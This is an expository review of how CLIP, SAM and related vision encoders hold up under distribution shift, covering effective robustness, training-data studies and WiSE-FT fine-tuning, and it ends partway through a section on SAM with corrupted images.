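# Robustness of CLIP and SAM under Distribution Shift, and Whether Object-Centric and Concept-Based Representations Help

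## What CLIP and SAM do, and what a distribution shift is

CLIP and SAM are computer-vision foundation models, which means that their developers trained them once on very broad data and other people reuse them for many purposes, including images and tasks for which nobody tuned them. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a piece of text fits an image. SAM (the Segment Anything Model), which Meta released in 2023, outlines an object once a user has pointed to it. Both lose accuracy when the images they are used on differ systematically from their training images, which researchers call distribution shift. One line of research tries to reduce this drop in accuracy by making the model represent a scene explicitly, as separate objects, named properties or relations between things.

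### How CLIP matches images with text

A conventional image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled pictures, and adding a category means collecting more labels and training again. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, replaced the labels with text that accompanies pictures on the web. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

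CLIP consists of two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector, or list of numbers. One encodes images and the other encodes text, and both produce vectors of the same size, scaled to length one. The similarity of an image and a text is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. In each training step CLIP takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and compares every image with every text. That makes about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers the others. For image i the penalty is

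−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ],

where s(i, j) is the cosine between image i and text j, multiplied by a scale factor that CLIP also learns. The penalty is small when the image's own caption scores far above all the other captions in the batch. CLIP computes the same quantity from the side of the texts and averages the two.

Radford and colleagues chose matching over captioning because it was more efficient. Their first model predicted captions word by word, and it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred. Switching the simpler model from prediction to matching improved its efficiency by another factor of four. The choice also matters for robustness, because matching rewards the model for using anything in the picture that helps to single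 out the caption, including the scenery.

Zero-shot classification, which means classification without training on the task's own labelled examples, needs nothing beyond these two encoders. The user writes one short text per class, CLIP encodes the texts, and the class whose vector lies closest to the image vector wins. Suppose that vectors had only three entries, that a photograph of a cow in a pasture had the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and that the scale factor were 10:

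| Text | Text vector | Cosine with the image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a cow" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 83% |
| "a photo of a horse" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 17% |
| "a photo of a boat" | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | under 0.01% |

To add a fourth class, the user writes a fourth text. With classes defined this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a conventional classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

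### How SAM outlines an object

Segmentation means deciding which pixels belong to an object, and the resulting set of pixels is a mask. SAM produces a mask in response to a prompt, which indicates where the object is. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, which has three parts. The image encoder is a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch using information from all the others. This part requires the most computation, but it runs only once per image. The prompt encoder turns the prompt into vectors that record its position and type. The mask decoder uses the prompt vectors and the image vectors to update each other in two rounds, then computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. Once the image encoder has run, each new prompt takes about 50 milliseconds in a web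 browser.

A point prompt is a click on the object, or on background that should be excluded. A box prompt is a rectangle drawn around the object. A polygon prompt is a loose outline of the object, made by joining a few points with straight lines. Filling in the polygon gives a rough mask, which SAM also accepts as a prompt.

A single click is often ambiguous, since a user who clicks on a shirt may want to select the shirt or the person wearing it. A model with one output would average the possible masks, so SAM returns three, each with an estimate of its accuracy. During training, only the best of the three counts towards the loss. In practice, three masks are enough for most cases in which a click could refer to a whole object, a part or a subpart.

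The training masks came largely from SAM itself. Annotators first labeled 4.3 million masks by hand with help from an early version, then added 5.9 million more for less prominent objects. In the last stage, the model ran without annotators, prompted with a 32 by 32 grid of points on each image, and produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. The annotators did not record what the objects were called, so the original SAM learned object boundaries without names.

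### DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels

Most of the object-based methods build on a third model, DINOv2. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained an image encoder without labels or captions, because a caption only approximates what an image contains. Most of the 142 million training images came from a pool of 1.2 billion web images and were chosen for their resemblance to existing curated collections. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The student also receives images with some patches hidden and learns to match the teacher's vectors for those patches. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student, so training needs no outside source of answers.

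The second exercise gives DINOv2 good dense features, meaning one vector for each image patch. Corresponding parts of similar objects get similar vectors even when pose and style differ. These features work well on new tasks with the encoder unchanged, so they are the natural baseline for any method that adds explicit structure on top of them.

### Five kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained or tuned on and the images it is used on. The term covers at least five situations, and all of them can arise for a cow classifier trained on photographs of pastures.

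A change of style or domain alters the look of the whole image but not the categories. For example, the classifier might receive drawings of cows or photographs from another continent. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, includes satellite images from different regions and molecules with different chemical scaffolds. It uses the term "domain generalisation" for tasks where the training and test domains do not overlap.

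Image corruption, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog or heavy compression, degrades an image without changing the scene it shows. It weakens the evidence for the right answer across the whole image, so in a photo of a cow on grass, both the cow and the grass become harder to recognize.

When an object appears against an unusual background, the evidence for the object is still in the image, but the background adds misleading evidence. In the toy example above, let the third entry of each vector stand for sea and sand, which often appear in pictures whose captions mention boats. A cow on a beach might then have the vector (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). Its cosine with the cow text falls to 0.58, its cosine with the boat text rises to 0.80, and the classifier predicts "boat" with a probability of 87%. The background here is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a label in the training data without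 determining it. Such cases can also occur in the training data. *WILDS* uses the term subpopulation shift when the training and test data contain the same groups and only their proportions differ.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known properties. For example, a model that has learned from red cubes and blue spheres may have to describe a blue cube, which requires it to recognise both the colour and the shape and attach them to the same object. This differs from the example of the cow on a beach, which also combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way, because an animal classifier should ignore the beach.

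Deliberate attack differs from the other four because an opponent picks the image. The attacker searches for the pixel change that raises the model's error most while staying too small for people to notice. Random noise of the same size usually does little harm. Accuracy under attack therefore measures the worst case near each image, while accuracy on blurred or redrawn images is an average over those images.

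A method that helps with one of these problems may not help with another. Separating the cow from its background could help a model recognize it on the beach, but doesn't obviously help against blur, which degrades the cow too, or against an attacker, who can alter the cow's own pixels. A claim that a representation is "more robust" therefore means little unless the author specifies the shift.

### Why weak supervision is a separate difficulty

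Weak supervision is guidance that takes less work to produce than a full mask, such as a box, a few points or a coarse polygon. A user may give SAM a rough prompt, or an engineer adapting SAM to new images may have only rough annotations to train on. Supervision can be weak even when the images have not changed. *Improving the Generalization of Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports the original SAM's scores on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with each type of prompt: 74.29 with boxes, 65.42 with polygons and 56.36 with points. The images are the same in each case, so unfamiliar images cannot explain the 18-point gap between the box and point scores. If an experiment changes both the image domain and the type of prompt, researchers can tell which one caused a fall in accuracy only if they also vary each one separately.

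### Accuracy, worst-group accuracy and mIoU

Accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. Suppose a test set has 90 images of cows in pastures and 10 of cows on beaches. If a model classifies 88 of the pasture images and 4 of the beach images correctly, its accuracy is 92%.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. *WILDS* typically uses this measure under subpopulation shift, because average accuracy can be high even when the model does badly on one subgroup. The groups must be chosen in advance, and the measure is unstable when a group is small. With ten beach images, one more correct answer adds ten percentage points.

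Pixel accuracy is a poor measure for masks. If an object covers 100 pixels in a picture of 10,000, a model that marks nothing gets 99% of the pixels right. Intersection over union (IoU) avoids this by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, so the empty prediction scores 0. If a model marks 120 pixels and 80 of them are on the object, the union is 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 pixels and the IoU is 80/140, about 0.57. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages these values over objects or categories, depending on the benchmark. If a second object scores 0.80, the mIoU over the two objects is about 0.69, which papers usually print as 69.

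### The current generation of models

Much of the research on robustness still uses the original CLIP, SAM and DINOv2, although their developers and competitors have since released newer models. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind encoder in CLIP's line that is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or not. It also learns to write captions and to locate the regions they describe. The last fifth of training adds objectives like those of DINOv2, which improve the encoder's dense features. SigLIP 2 remains a strong choice, and versions of it hold the top nine places in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which compares image encoders as components of language models that accept pictures.

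Tschannen and colleagues also report zero-shot accuracy for SigLIP 2 and CLIP at the same model size and image resolution. On ImageNet, SigLIP 2 scores 78.2% and CLIP 68.3%. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, they score 71.4% and 61.9%. Each model loses between six and seven points, so SigLIP 2, the newer model, is more accurate on both sets but hasn't narrowed the gap between them. The improvement is larger on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, where CLIP scores 55.3% and SigLIP 2 73.6%. Because a generally better model tends to improve on shifted images as well, researchers use the term effective robustness for accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

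*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the successor to DINOv2, scaled the encoder to 7 billion parameters. It found that the dense features of large models deteriorate during long training, and countered this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those from an earlier stage of training. With the encoder frozen, a segmentation system built on it reaches an mIoU of 63.0 on ADE20k, a benchmark of varied indoor and outdoor scenes.

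Connecting such patch vectors to words has proved harder. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *TIPSv2* that recent image-text encoders still match individual patches poorly with the names of what they show, and that the largest models are often worse at this than smaller ones. They traced part of the problem to the hidden-patch exercise, which supervises only the vectors of the hidden patches. Extending it to all patches raised their largest model's mIoU from 3.5 to 17.6 on a 150-class benchmark that required segmenting images from class names alone.

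SAM has changed the most. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) still accepts points, boxes and masks as prompts, and adds prompts in words. Given "striped cat", the model finds and outlines every striped cat in an image or short video. One component estimates whether the concept is present, others estimate where, and the model multiplies the two estimates to get the final score. The training data include 4 million different phrases. *SAM 3.1* (Meta, 2026) mainly speeds up video processing by following up to 16 objects in one pass. Distribution shift remains a problem for this generation. Meta acknowledges that SAM 3 has trouble with specialist terms such as "platelet" in medical and scientific images, but says that fine-tuning on a small number of annotated examples adapts it quickly.

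### Explicit structure or dense features

SAM 3 outputs separate objects, labelled with names the user supplies. The proposals discussed here instead put structure inside the model, between the encoder and the answer. Some divide the dense features among a few vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object. Concept bottleneck models score named properties and predict the label from those scores alone. Other methods build a graph of how the objects relate.

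Giving a model explicit objects, concepts or relations could make it more robust, because a classifier that receives the cow separately from the beach can ignore the beach. But good dense features may already contain everything the structured version would extract, in which case the extra step can only lose information or divide the scene wrongly. Comparisons are hard to interpret because a structured method often also uses a stronger encoder, additional training or the true labels, any of which could produce the gain. The question is whether explicit structure makes a model more robust than the dense features it already has when these other factors are held equal.

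## How robust CLIP is, and how much of it comes from the training data

CLIP keeps more of its accuracy on unfamiliar images than conventional classifiers do. Any method that adds object or concept representations to CLIP starts with this advantage, so a fair test of those additions must compare the method with CLIP alone. The evidence, mostly from classification tests built around ImageNet, suggests that CLIP's training images are the main cause of its robustness. On sketches and paintings, much of the robustness comes from having similar images in the training data.

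### Test sets derived from ImageNet

To measure robustness, researchers use test sets that share ImageNet's classes but contain other pictures. Five of them recur in most of the studies:

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by a procedure that closely follows the original one |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures, for 200 of the classes |
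| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and settings, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong, for 200 of the classes |

These are natural shifts, meaning that nobody altered the images after collecting them. Synthetic shifts come from altering images, for example with blur, noise or adversarial perturbations. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found at most a weak relation between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to natural ones.

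### How to calculate effective robustness

Taori and colleagues also introduced effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

The prediction comes from a line fitted to many standard models, with ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. Raw percentages produce a curve, since no model can exceed 100%. The usual remedy is to convert each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale the points lie close to a straight line with slope w and intercept b:

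logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w · logit(ordinary accuracy) + b

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

Suppose that the fit gave w = 1 and b = −ln 4. The shift would then divide every model's odds of a correct answer by four. Three imaginary models might score as follows:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Odds | Odds after the shift | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
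|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% | 45% | +18 points |
| C | 90% | 9 | 2.25 | 69% | 65% | −4 points |

Model B has the highest effective robustness and the lowest accuracy under shift. Model C is the better choice for someone who only needs correct answers on shifted images. Effective robustness helps to explain what makes models robust, but it doesn't rank them by usefulness. For example, Taori and colleagues found that on a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attack averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but in a comparison limited to ResNet-50 models, that training lowered accuracy under shift by 8.5 points.

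The line fits some test sets much better than others. It explains almost all of the variation between standard models on ImageNet-V2 and about 95% on ObjectNet. It fits ImageNet-A poorly because that test set was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance, while the scores of stronger models rise steeply, so a single line cannot describe both groups. Several later studies exclude ImageNet-A for this reason.

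Before CLIP, hardly anything raised effective robustness on natural shifts. Of the methods Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied data helped on several shifts, and the gains were small. The best of the more accurate models gained 2.1 points on the shifts between datasets. Another model, trained on 300 million images, gained nothing.

### CLIP's result in 2021

OpenAI tested zero-shot CLIP on seven natural shifts when it released the model: the five in the table above and two sets of video frames. CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. If a conventional classifier fell from 76% to 56%, a model with a 75% smaller gap would fall from 76% to 71%.

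Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP is more robust even on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs of the same kind as ImageNet's. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on it, whereas OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. No earlier change to the training method had achieved a similar improvement. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so this result alone could not establish which differences made it more robust.

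### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the text prompts that define the classes at test time, and the loss that matches images with texts. The number of images was the easiest to rule out, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images together, without changing the relationship between the two.

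To test whether captions make CLIP more robust, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, a dataset of images with both captions and class labels. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images from the photo site Flickr. They then trained a CLIP model with the text and a conventional classifier with the labels, using the same type of image encoder for both. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions, made the new CLIP model more accurate but did not increase its effective robustness.

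Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a varied set of images and removing almost all of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it do show effective robustness. They took an encoder trained on these images without the captions and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. Its effective robustness was similar to that of CLIP trained on the same collection. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, while CLIP scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

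The prompts and the loss explained little of CLIP's robustness. Across more than a hundred combinations of prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Other methods that learn by comparing images gained little or no effective robustness when they trained on ImageNet. The main cause was therefore the kind of images CLIP was trained on. Captions contribute indirectly, because they let developers use varied web images without labelling them by hand.

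*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) later compared the internal features of 16 robust CLIP encoders from six training sets with those of less robust models of the same designs. It also found that CLIP trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness. The robust encoders' features represented many distinct human concepts, but so did those of the less robust encoders trained on ImageNet-Captions, so representing many concepts is not enough to make a model robust. This leaves open whether a classifier that must use only those concepts would do better.

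### Which data helps with which shift

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP models trained on images from six sources: Flickr (YFCC), two general web collections (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Reddit, Wikipedia and Shutterstock stock photos. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. All six sources produced the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy.

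When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 15 million pairs, half from YFCC and half from LAION, the models fell on a line between those for the two separate sources. Mixing therefore did not combine the sources' strengths. Doubling the total to 30 million pairs barely moved that line, but changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Adding data from a weaker source can thus reduce robustness to a particular shift, even though the training set becomes larger and more varied.

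This fits better with the idea that each collection helps on the shifts whose images it resembles than with the idea that variety produces one general kind of robustness.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

The simplest version of that explanation is that CLIP was trained on the test images or close copies of them. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so researchers study the question with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

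A sketch's similarity to images in CLIP's training data, measured as the cosine between their vectors from a CLIP encoder, predicted accuracy well. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This correlation does not prove that similar training images cause the higher accuracy, because common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web.

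Mayilvahanan and colleagues then removed the similar images from LAION and retrained CLIP from scratch. For each test picture, they found the nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test picture than that neighbour. This left the LAION data no more similar to the test set than ImageNet was. To save computing time, they used a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. They also added ImageNet's training images to it.

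| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. Its accuracy was still far above the roughly 14% expected of ImageNet-trained models that do equally well on ordinary images. The close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

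However, if a test picture is a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar sketches of dogs from the training data but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and ships. CLIP could still learn from those what sketches look like in general and combine this with what it has learned about dogs from photographs, which would be a form of compositional generalisation. Measuring how well CLIP handles a style absent from the training data requires removing every image in that style.

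### Training on photographs alone

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They then used classifiers trained on these labels to sort the rest of the de-duplicated collection. They kept an image only if the classifier's confidence passed a strict threshold, set so that it was right 98% of the time on held-out examples.

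The resulting datasets were LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs and realistic images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures. According to the same classifiers, at least 6.4% of the training images in the 2023 experiment were still renditions after the removal of close matches to all six test sets.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on several datasets of 57 million images each. They tested the models on cleaned versions of the ImageNet variants and of DomainNet, a benchmark with the same classes in several styles. They cleaned the test sets because many contained pictures of the wrong kind.

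| Training data, 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The second row is the most informative, because the total number of images stays the same and accuracy on natural images hardly changes. Replacing under a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions. The accuracy on renditions before the replacement may be slightly too high, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time could leave around a million misplaced images in LAION-Natural, some of them renditions.

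The loss in accuracy did not shrink as the training set grew. With 4 to 57 million training images, CLIP trained without renditions was only about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition test sets as CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. OpenAI's CLIP had about seven times as many training images as the largest of these models, so applying the result to it is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one because the ratio was steady across this range.

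Training on photographs still helps CLIP recognize renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. The two experiments are consistent because CLIP needs many sketches in its training data, but not a close copy of each test sketch. Its high scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore poor evidence that it can handle a style absent from its training data.

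Renditions in the training data do not fully explain CLIP's robustness. Among models with the same ordinary accuracy, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural did as well on the photographs in ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as CLIP trained on the mixed data, and better than models trained on ImageNet. The likely cause is that its training photographs are more varied than ImageNet's, but no experiment has yet isolated which property of those photographs matters.

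### Which images count as ordinary

All these comparisons use ImageNet as the ordinary test set, even for CLIP models that never trained on it, and this choice can change which models appear more robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ordinary set was drawn from YFCC.

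The reversal has a simple cause. A model does relatively badly on an ordinary test set that differs from its own training data. A low ordinary score leads to a low prediction for the shifted set, and the model then exceeds that prediction easily. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting shifted accuracy from two ordinary accuracies, x on ImageNet and y on a test set from the other training source:

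logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

A plane replaces the fitted line and describes the models much better. In the comparison between ImageNet and LAION models, it explains 98% of the variation on ImageNet-R, up from 22% with the line. Average effective robustness falls from 5.96 points to zero for the LAION models and from 2.59 points to 0.77 for the YFCC models.

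This mainly changes how to interpret CLIP's robustness. CLIP still classifies many more sketches correctly than an ImageNet model does, but the difference is what one would expect from a model that has learned a different range of images. The correction may also remove some of the effect under study. At least 7.9% of the de-duplicated LAION images are renditions, so a test set drawn from LAION probably contains some, and accuracy on it then partly measures skill with renditions. Researchers also cannot apply the correction to OpenAI's CLIP, because that requires a test set that matches the training data, which is private.

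### Comparisons with supervised and newer models

A conventional classifier can also be more accurate than CLIP. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with supervised models of the same size. The supervised models were trained first on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, then on the standard 1,000-class version. They scored 85.5% on ImageNet, while the CLIP models scored 66% to 67%. The supervised models were also more accurate on most of the shifted variants, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, but CLIP was more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

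This pattern fits the data explanation, since LAION contains millions of renditions and ImageNet very few. It also reflects the supervised models' advantage of having trained on exactly the classes in the test, as Vishniakov and colleagues point out. For a task with a fixed list of classes and plenty of labelled photographs, a supervised model may be more accurate even under shift. CLIP's advantage is greatest when the style changes or when labelled examples are lacking.

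Tests of newer encoders rarely hold the training data fixed, which makes their gains hard to explain. The 2025 scores for SigLIP 2 and CLIP allow a rough estimate of whether SigLIP 2 is more robust than its ImageNet accuracy implies. CLIP's odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The same factor would put SigLIP 2 at about 67% on ObjectNet, but it scored 73.6%. On ImageNet-V2, the same calculation predicts 73.0%, slightly above its score of 71.4%. SigLIP 2 therefore seems to have improved more than its ImageNet accuracy implies on unusual poses and settings, but not on new photographs of the usual kind. The estimate assumes a slope of 1 on the log-odds scale and uses only one reference model. SigLIP 2 also differs from CLIP in both data and training objectives, so we can't tell from these scores which of them helped.

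*CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) holds the image-text data fixed and attributes its gains to architecture. It replaces both of CLIP's encoders with Mamba networks. A transformer, the usual design, compares all parts of an image or text with one another directly, while a Mamba network reads them in sequence and keeps a running summary. All the models were trained on the same 12 million image-text pairs, and their image encoders started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The best CLIMP model averaged 35.2% over five ImageNet variants, compared with 33.2% for the best transformer.

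Almost all of this gain comes from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The CLIMP version with the Mamba-2 text encoder scored 49.8% on it, and the best transformer scored 40.1%. On the other four variants (V2, R, A and Sketch), the two models averaged 31.6% and 31.5%. The CLIMP version was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet, at 43.5% against 40.7%, so one would expect it to score higher under shift too. The results therefore don't show a general gain in effective robustness, and on the other four variants they don't contradict the explanation that robustness comes from the training data.

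### What fine-tuning does to robustness

Users often fine-tune CLIP, which means that they continue its training on labelled examples of their own task. This usually improves accuracy on that task and weakens robustness. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, give OpenAI's scores for its largest CLIP model before and after the lightest form of fine-tuning, which leaves the encoder alone and fits only a new final layer to ImageNet's labels:

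| Test set | Zero-shot | With a new final layer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.3% | 71.8% | −1.5 |

The model gained 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNet-V2, the variant most like it, but lost accuracy on the other four. This may be because the new layer relies on cues that work mainly in ImageNet's photographs, such as typical backgrounds. The encoder is identical in both cases, so a classifier can be less robust even when it uses features that can support robust answers. Crabbé and colleagues found that robustness shrank but remained substantial after fine-tuning for almost all the training sets they examined.

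The size of the loss depends on training settings that users cannot easily tune. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in settings such as the learning rate could considerably alter accuracy under shift, while accuracy on the target task did not show which setting was best. More aggressive fine-tuning tended to raise accuracy on the target task and lower it elsewhere.

### Averaging the weights with the original model

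Their remedy, WiSE-FT, keeps the original model and averages it with the fine-tuned one. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a connection that had a weight of 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards gets a weight of 0.4. The outcome is a single network of the original size, so it takes no longer to run than either of the two.

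When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. This helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch of a cow 3 points higher for "cow" than for "horse", and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point higher for "horse". The average score is still 1 point higher for "cow".

There is no such guarantee for a whole network, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks typically gives results no better than chance. WiSE-FT works because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight path between the two sets of weights, though they could not fully explain why.

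On the five ImageNet variants, WiSE-FT improved average accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. It beat the zero-shot model under shift by 1 to 9 points, so it can do more than restore the accuracy that fine-tuning removed. The midpoint, α = 0.5, was close to the best choice in most experiments. On six further shifts, WiSE-FT gained 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, including 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs from *WILDS*. It never lost more than 0.3 points on the original task.

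Part of this advantage remains under the stricter measure, which uses two ordinary test sets. Shi and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of 4.7 points with WiSE-FT and 2.0 points with plain fine-tuning. They drew no firm conclusion, because it is unclear what counts as the training data of a model made by averaging two others.

WiSE-FT is a demanding baseline for structured methods because it needs so little extra compute. Papers that fine-tune CLIP with added objects or concepts and report better accuracy under shift should also report results for a plainly fine-tuned CLIP averaged with the original. However, the midpoint (α = 0.5) was no longer close to the best setting for weights produced by a different fine-tuning method in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), possibly because those weights had moved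 too far from the original for the models between them to stay accurate.

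## How SAM fails on unfamiliar images and under rough prompts

SAM can produce a poor mask for three reasons. Blur, noise or compression may have degraded the image. The image may be sharp but come from a domain where object edges look different, such as medical scans or photographs of camouflaged animals. Or the prompt may be too loose to indicate which region the user means.

SAM's billion training masks come mostly from natural photographs, where an object usually differs from its surroundings in colour, brightness or texture and has a visible edge. Blur and noise weaken that edge without moving it. But in a brain scan, the border between a tumour and the swollen tissue around it may be fainter than other borders nearby, and a camouflaged animal has almost no visible outline. SAM may then follow a clear edge that isn't the object's. A rough prompt causes errors even on an ordinary photograph,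 because several masks can fit the same few clicks.

### Blur, noise and compression

Schiappa, Azad and colleagues tested seven segmentation models in *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (2024). They altered the images of COCO and ADE20K in 17 ways, each at five strengths, and calculated how much of its accuracy A each model kept:

relative robustness = 1 − (A on clean images − A on altered images) / A on clean images

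SAM needs prompts, so two systems paired it with a detector, a separate model that finds objects and draws boxes around them. On degraded COCO images, these systems kept 80% and 81% of their accuracy. Mask2Former, a conventional segmentation model, also kept 81% with a large encoder, but only 68% with a small one. SAM's much larger set of training masks therefore gave it no visible advantage over Mask2Former with the large encoder. Blur and compression reduced accuracy the most for all the models. The SAM systems' figures include the detectors' errors, so they don't measure SAM's robustness alone.

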